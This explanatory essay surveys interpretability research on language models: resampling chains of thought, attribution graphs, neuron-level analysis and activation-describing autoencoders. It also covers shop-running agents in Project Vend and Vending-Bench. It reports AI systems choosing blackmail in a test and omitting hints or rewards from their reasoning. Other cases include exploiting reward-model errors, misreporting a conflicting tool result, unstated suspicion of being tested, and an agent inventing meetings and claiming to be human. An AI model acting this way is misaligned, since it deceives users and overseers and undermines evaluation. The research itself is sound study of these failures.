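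One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked toward 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when the model began converting the number to decimal and then to binary. The conversion gave 19, and the model detected the conflict with 20. More than 50 sentences after sentence 13, it wrote that leading zeros do not count. The method of forced answers misses the role of sentence 13 because the model has not yet calculated anything at that point.

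Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains of thought, but the average correlation was only 0.20. This is partly due to sampling noise and partly because blocking attention measures only direct effects, whereas resampling also includes indirect ones. The choice of problems also matters, because if a model always gives the same answer, resampling finds no important sentences, even though the answer may depend on several of them.

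### Edits that the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues found that rewriting a sentence by hand, the simplest way to test its effect, can be misleading. In the blackmail scenario, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or pointed out other options. Sentences written by people or taken from other models or contexts hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, and the model often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

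Earlier experiments with handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much the written reasoning matters. But the alternative can test only sentences that the model has some chance of writing at that point, so it reveals little about how the model would respond to an unfamiliar thought.

A deleted idea often comes back, so Macar and colleagues also count how many times they have to intervene before it stops returning, and call this its resilience. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, while important planning sentences were harder to remove.

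The same team used a form of resampling that takes less compute to study how the model Qwen3-8B decides whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, restarted the model only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified made a rejection more likely, and sentences about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text has already made the rejection nearly certain.

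The versions differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested a Black woman, a White man or one of two other combinations of race and gender. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either. Yet the names changed which sentences the model wrote, and for Black women and White men these changes accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Grouping thousands of sentences in this way can reveal a bias that no single chain of thought would show.

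### When there is no single turning point

The decisive sentences are hard to identify from the text alone. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two sentences from one chain of thought about a geometry problem. Both begin with "Alternatively" and suggest that the model may have made an error. The first did not change the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer, but the second, which led the model to find a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps by reading the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the data allowed.

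Important steps were also rare, which made false alarms a problem. With 50 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so two neighbouring estimates often differ by ten points by chance alone, and a chain of thought can have hundreds of steps. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting changes in the curve and counted a step only if they were 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than ten points.

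Many of the curves Du and colleagues found have no turning point. When a small Qwen model reasoned at length, the correct answer was already more likely than not from the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% without long reasoning. A high starting probability shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, but it may still need the reasoning to get there, because each continuation from the first step includes all the later reasoning. Du and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. When the same model reasoned to a wrong answer, the probability of that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases and in one sudden step in 24%.

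Macar and colleagues also saw a gradual climb in an experiment with exam questions. They added a hint to the questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and took chains of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved longer and longer pieces of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The longer the piece, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. In such cases, the question of where the model went wrong has no precise answer.

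Some apparent turning points are products of the method. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems and allowed each continuation about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Under such a limit, the success rate can jump because the remaining work has become short enough to fit. Bulut therefore also let the models start from scratch with the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 problem-model combinations still qualified as a real breakthrough. The earlier reasoning did help, since continuing it worked better than starting again in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison. But it mostly saved computation, and a larger token budget usually made up for its absence. The same criticism applies wherever researchers limit the length of continuations.

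### Measuring influence on a fixed text

Resampling replaces the text that needs explaining with many other texts. Several methods keep the original text instead. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) looks for points where the probabilities were nearly tied or changed abruptly, then tests which earlier passages influenced the model there. This also works for unfinished or open-ended responses, which have no final answer to count. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how each part of a chain of thought affected the later parts that the model actually wrote. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, change the prompt, keep the response fixed, and measure how the probabilities shift at each token. This can show where a suggestion in the prompt affects the reasoning, even if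 the reasoning never mentions it.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities to score each token of the prompt. The score shows how much more likely the response is with that token than with the token unknown:

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with this token unknown})}$$

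Making a token unknown is different from deleting it. The prompt keeps its length, and any token in the vocabulary could fill the gap. The bottom of the fraction is an average over all these candidates, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. That fit depends on the words after the gap as well as those before it, but a language model only gives probabilities for what comes next. Bayes' rule solves the problem. The weight of a candidate $w$ is proportional to the probability of $w$ after the earlier words, times the probability of the later words once $w$ is in place:

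$$P(w \mid \text{before}, \text{after}) \propto P(w \mid \text{before}) \times P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, w)$$

Suppose the prompt is "Suggest a light dinner" and the assistant suggests soup. Suppose also that only "light", "quick" and "festive" could fill the adjective's place, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that they make soup 50%, 20% and 5% likely. The weighted average probability of soup is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.215. The score of "light" is the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.215, which is 0.84. If the user had written "festive" and still got soup, the score of "festive" would be −1.46, because that word makes soup less likely than average.

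Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven prompts and eight small models with at most two billion parameters each. One prompt contained a passage about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and a question about when the probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave the right year in a garbled response. The second half of the label, "age", had a negative score, and the candidate "entence", as in "Sentence", fitted better. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly. It gave the same clear answer with the nonsense label "Passentence".

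In most comparisons on six of the models, the method outperformed or came close to five established attribution methods. It has no settings to adjust, but it requires a calculation for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. The researchers ran it on a supercomputer's GPUs and had to force deterministic arithmetic to avoid rounding differences.

An important word can still get a low score. If a user mentions a sore throat twice, each mention makes the other easy to guess, so both can score near zero even if together they explain why the assistant suggested soup. The score also applies only to one exact wording of the response, so the same suggestion worded differently would need its own calculation.

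### Cost, and the limits of frequencies

Resampling takes far more computation than producing the original answer. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens, costing about two dollars, for each answer they analysed, which is why they studied so few questions. Restarting a model 100 times from each of the 144 sentences in a typical *Thought Anchors* text would take around 30 million tokens, if the continuations are about as long as the rest of the original. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for analysing a model's output afterwards than for monitoring the model as it works. With an agent, each continuation also needs new responses from websites, tools or people, although investigators have managed to resample a real incident involving Claude Mythos 5.

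The other limit of resampling is that it measures only frequencies, and more computation would not change that. Suppose it shows that an assistant suggests soup to 40% of users who have mentioned a sore throat, and would suggest it to 20% of the same users if they had not. We can't determine from these frequencies whether a particular user who mentioned a sore throat and got the suggestion would have got it anyway.

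Among 100 such users, 40 get soup, and 20 would have got it without the mention. The mention made the difference for half of the 40 if they include all of those 20, and for all 40 if they include none. The share could therefore be from 50% to 100%, and more runs would only make the 40% and 20% more precise. Keeping the Gumbel noise gives 50%, if everything other than soup counts as a single option, and a fresh draw gives 80%. A saved record of the noise would show whether the mention made the difference for this one user, but only for the particular sampler that produced the answer.

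## A sum traced inside the model, and the model's own account of it

Resampling shows how often a model gives each answer. To find out how the network arrives at those probabilities, researchers have to look at its activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described a method they had not found in its activations.

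### How to build an attribution graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. Besides attention layers, it has multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. These layers consist of neurons, each of which turns many input numbers into one output number. At the time, many researchers thought interpreting neurons one by one was hopeless, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

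Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the MLP layers. It has 30 million units, called features, and its training favoured having only a few active at once. As a result, many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it.

The substitute reproduces the original only approximately. For each prompt, the researchers add the differences back in as "error nodes", which correct the numbers but which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. With these patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature $s$ on another feature $t$ is a product of two numbers:

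$$\text{influence}_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$. If a feature with an activity of 2 has a connection of 1.5 to another feature, it adds 3 to that feature's input. A negative connection would reduce the input.

An attribution graph maps these influences from the tokens of the prompt to the token the model predicts. A complete graph is far too large to read, so the researchers remove the features and connections that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.

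The resulting graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change the activity of some features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

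### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, the model computes the sum along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths raise the score of "95".

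The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is seven away. The last digit has to be exact, and for this the model has in effect memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people do.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the addition and does not merely respond to text that looks like a sum.

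When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph shows no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 in this conversation, in case the model had used another method there, and found the same features as before.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition and learning to add in different ways. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying the one. It learned to add through many small adjustments to its internal numbers that improved its predictions. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the calculation.

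Nobody could have detected the mismatch from the answers. As long as the model adds correctly, the schoolbook account predicts every sum, so it would do very well on the prediction test by Mayne and colleagues. Even a mistake might not show which method the model used, because an answer of 85 could come from a forgotten carry or from an estimate that was too low.

### What the graph misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

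One large omission is that the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them, so it cannot show why the model took information from one token and not another. In a French prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", the features for opposites seemed to work mainly by changing which tokens the attention layers attended to, and the graph could not show this.

The substitute may also reach the right output by different steps from the original model, so some chains of influence in a graph may not exist in the original. Interventions only partly rule this out, because the procedure guarantees that their effects in some layers will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" and 1998.

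Such checks matter because interpretability methods can find patterns where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis, they found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. Similarly, several methods for explaining neural networks, including some that analyse features or causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

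### Can people read the neurons after all?

People would not need the substitute or its error nodes if they could read the neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons describe its computation about as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder. They built a tracing method that works on neurons directly.

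Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata calls this view mostly a misreading. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles". In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

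The essay argues that much of what looked like an arbitrary mixture comes from gradual growth. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated. But Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what counts as one job.

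Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model from Meta is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The only obvious thing these have in common is the output, which is "John" in both cases because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

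An explanation made of readable neurons can still be hard to follow, because it may involve so many of them. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of those neurons are recognisably related to the fact. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. When they switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the expert sub-networks of another Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

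That test of weak activations covered one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. A complete account of how a large model processes one token would therefore have many more parts, even if each part were clear.

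A few neurons are enough for some jobs. Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Detecting harmful text needs only a reliable signal, which is much easier to get than a full explanation of an answer.

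### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and influences it, so it could be a more faithful account of how the model reaches that answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced two examples. In one, the model needed the square root of 64, and it calculated 8 whatever answer the user had suggested. In the other, it had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the result by hand as 4. The graph shows that the model worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning led to the new one.

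In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how common such omissions are in reasoning models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

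They also trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

Newer models also give incomplete accounts of their behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without that line it always chose an odd one. The effect depended on the size of the reward and did not seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

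The most recent comparisons suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write an account of how it did so, but its answer no longer depends on that account.

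### Why it is still worth reading

A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. For a longer calculation, the model has to write intermediate results into its context and use them in later passes. The text is then part of the computation, as the resampling of mathematics problems showed. The text is more likely to omit a step that takes little computation, such as adopting a suggested answer.

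Even an unreliable record can be useful over many runs. Suppose a model mentions a hint in only 25% of the runs where it uses one. If each run has that same chance, the probability of at least one mention in ten runs is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} = 0.94$$

The real figure would be lower than 94% if the model almost never mentioned some hints, so a monitor should not count on it. But someone who reads ten chains of thought has a fair chance of finding an influence they would miss by reading only one.

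Reading the text also takes little effort, and another language model can do most of it. Anything the text mentions is worth following up, but the fact that it doesn't mention something proves little. Even an explicit motive needs testing, as the blackmail scenario showed.

### Turning activations into paragraphs

To find out what the written reasoning omits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation, a long list of numbers from one layer at one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and has to recreate the numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the recreated activation $\hat{h}$ similar to the original $h$. The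 measure is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. A score of 0 therefore means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

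The score doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable, so the two parts could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model, so that they started with normal English. When the researchers later paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in what the words mean.

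The method is useful when investigators do not yet know what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed the vodka to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, whose prompts someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

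In another case, the user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that number. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem.

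The descriptions can also contain suspicions that the model never writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 in the same blackmail scenario. In one transcript, it decided against blackmail without mentioning a test in its reasoning, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness.

To measure it, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged two of 50 sampled real programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. The percentages can be used to compare evaluations, but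 not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

On the blackmail test, the method showed less evaluation awareness than the model's written reasoning did. The model expressed its suspicion in a small part of a long text, and a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed that part. The descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it. The method can therefore supplement reading the chain of thought but cannot replace it.

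The method's main fault is that its descriptions contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a king or a source that the text doesn't mention. The rate of such false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which they can check against the text itself. They have no such check for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

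The verbalizer is also a language model, so it can add plausible inferences that the activation does not contain. The model's account of its sum has the same weakness. One check is to edit a description, have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activation. When the researchers changed the descriptions for a rhyming couplet from a rabbit to a mouse, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

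The method also needs about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Investigators therefore have to choose which moments of a long agent run to examine.

### Scores for single words

Researchers can read an activation with less computation by scoring it against single words. Tools that do this are called lenses, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes a family of them. Two such tools are the template lens and the Jacobian lens, and the Jacobian lens is a good example of how lenses can work.

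An activation in the middle of a network is not yet in the form that the last layer turns into token scores. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at one layer would change each number at a later one. The lens averages many such tables from different tokens into one fixed table per layer. Multiplying an activation by this table gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the lens works well on the question about Dallas, "Texas" should score highly at some point, even though the model never writes it.

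Some token positions contribute very noisy values that spoil the average, and the list of high-scoring words can include spurious ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried to fix these problems. Their version sorts activations into groups, makes a separate table for each, mostly discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out some of the spurious words. In their tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

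A list of single words also leaves out how the words relate. If "soup" scores highly, the model may be about to suggest soup, or it may be processing a remark that the user is tired of it. Errors in a lens can affect other findings too. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons contribute, so their figure of about 1% depends partly on the quality of that lens.

### From the probabilities to the draw

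Attribution graphs and traces through neurons come closest to explaining why a token had the probability it did, because they follow influences all the way to its score. Natural language autoencoders and lenses describe what an activation contains at one point, which the model may not use. To show that this content is part of the explanation, researchers have to change the activation and measure the effect on the output. A chain of thought affects the probabilities of later tokens because it is in the context, but it may not mention everything else that affected them. An account given after the answer, like the one about carrying the 1, cannot have affected it.

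None of these methods explains the draw. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The supposed errors included a preference for answers that encourage people to vote or to call the emergency number 9-1-1. When a user asked about top law schools, the model listed five and advised the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime.

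The researchers had the model continue its response from the end of the list 50 times. It mentioned 9-1-1 in 42% of the continuations and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. The attribution graph showed that features for the reward model's errors raised the scores of phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", and of both kinds of advice. When the researchers suppressed those features, the rates fell to 6% and 0%. The graph therefore helps explain why the model almost always added irrelevant advice. But it doesn't explain why this user got the advice about 9-1-1 instead of the advice to vote, because that depended on random sampling.

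## A shop run by an assistant: small chances over long runs

When a random draw adds irrelevant advice to one answer, the effect usually ends with the conversation, but when an agent works for weeks, such effects persist in its notes, its accounts and its customers' expectations. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how it went.

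The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

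### How customers' messages led to losses

Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but the shop lost money. One employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted metal cubes, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes to sell at a loss.

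Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and other people then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off if they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius replied "You make an excellent point!" and later announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

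Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. That would explain the discounts, but not all the mistakes. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made an $85 profit, yet Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

### The claim to be a person

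On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*.

The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that the date was April 1. In its notes, it described a meeting with security that never took place, where it was told that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the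 shop.

Anthropic wrote that "we do not understand what exactly triggered the identity confusion", and that it was unclear how Claudius recovered. It mentioned as a possible influence that Claudius had discovered some of the deception in its setup, which included using Slack when its instructions said email. The invented meeting may have helped to end the episode by putting an explanation into the notes that fitted both the strange messages and a return to normal, but this is a guess from the order of events.

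One run cannot show whether the episode was a rare accident or something this model would often do in the same situation. Resampling from the afternoon of March 31, with someone standing in for the employees, could help answer this, but Anthropic describes no such test.

### What the next phase changed

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a phase in which the shop did much better. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. By then almost everything about the agent had changed. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with new instructions, a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

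Claudius also worked with other agents. One designed T-shirts and other merchandise. Another, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius and Cash sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

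Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before answering a product request. This is plausible, because the rule addresses the mistake behind the cheap metal cubes. But the experiment cannot confirm it, because Anthropic kept changing the setup and its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Nobody ran the new model with the old instructions, or the old model with the new ones, as a controlled comparison would require.

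The agents still accepted claims without evidence. When one employee claimed that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, Claudius believed it and ended up announcing that a staff member named Mihir was the new chief executive. The agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

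Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease and put an AI system called Luna in charge (Keegan, 2026, *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*). That August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written.

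### The same job, simulated many times

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs had built a simulated version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which a model could do the same job repeatedly. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for its vending machine. It orders goods by email from suppliers whose replies another model writes, and a formula determines what customers buy. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The agent always has the last 30,000 tokens of its history in context, and it can save notes.

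Each model did five runs, scored by what the business was worth at the end:

| Model | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |

A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on average, but only three of its five runs made money. Its worst result, $476, is the starting balance minus twelve daily fees. One Gemini 1.5 Flash run did well, and the other four failed within days without selling anything.

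*AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, points out that final scores show little about why agents succeed or fail. Backlund and Petersson looked for the reasons in the transcripts and found that the failures usually began in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent treated the goods as delivered, although they might arrive later in the day. It tried to stock the machine and got an error message. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent started looking for other explanations.

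The models then behaved in very different ways. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini wrote the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

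Backlund and Petersson also tested whether runs failed because the agent's memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the 30,000-token memory filled was only 0.167. This low figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory filled, while most of the models stopped after. Without it, the correlation among the other eight is about 0.81. Even a high correlation would not prove that full memory causes failure, because a model that uses more messages per simulated day reaches both points in fewer days.

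Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, larger memories gave worse results than smaller ones. Running out of memory therefore does not explain the failures, though a long history may have done some harm.

Newer models are much more reliable. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year, adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages per run. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074 (about 7%), over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came next with $11,182, plus or minus $2,094 (about 19%). The best models now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, whereas in 2025 every model's activity fell over time.

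But five runs can easily miss a rare disaster. If one run in twenty went badly wrong, all five would still go well 77% of the time.

### The arithmetic of repeated chance

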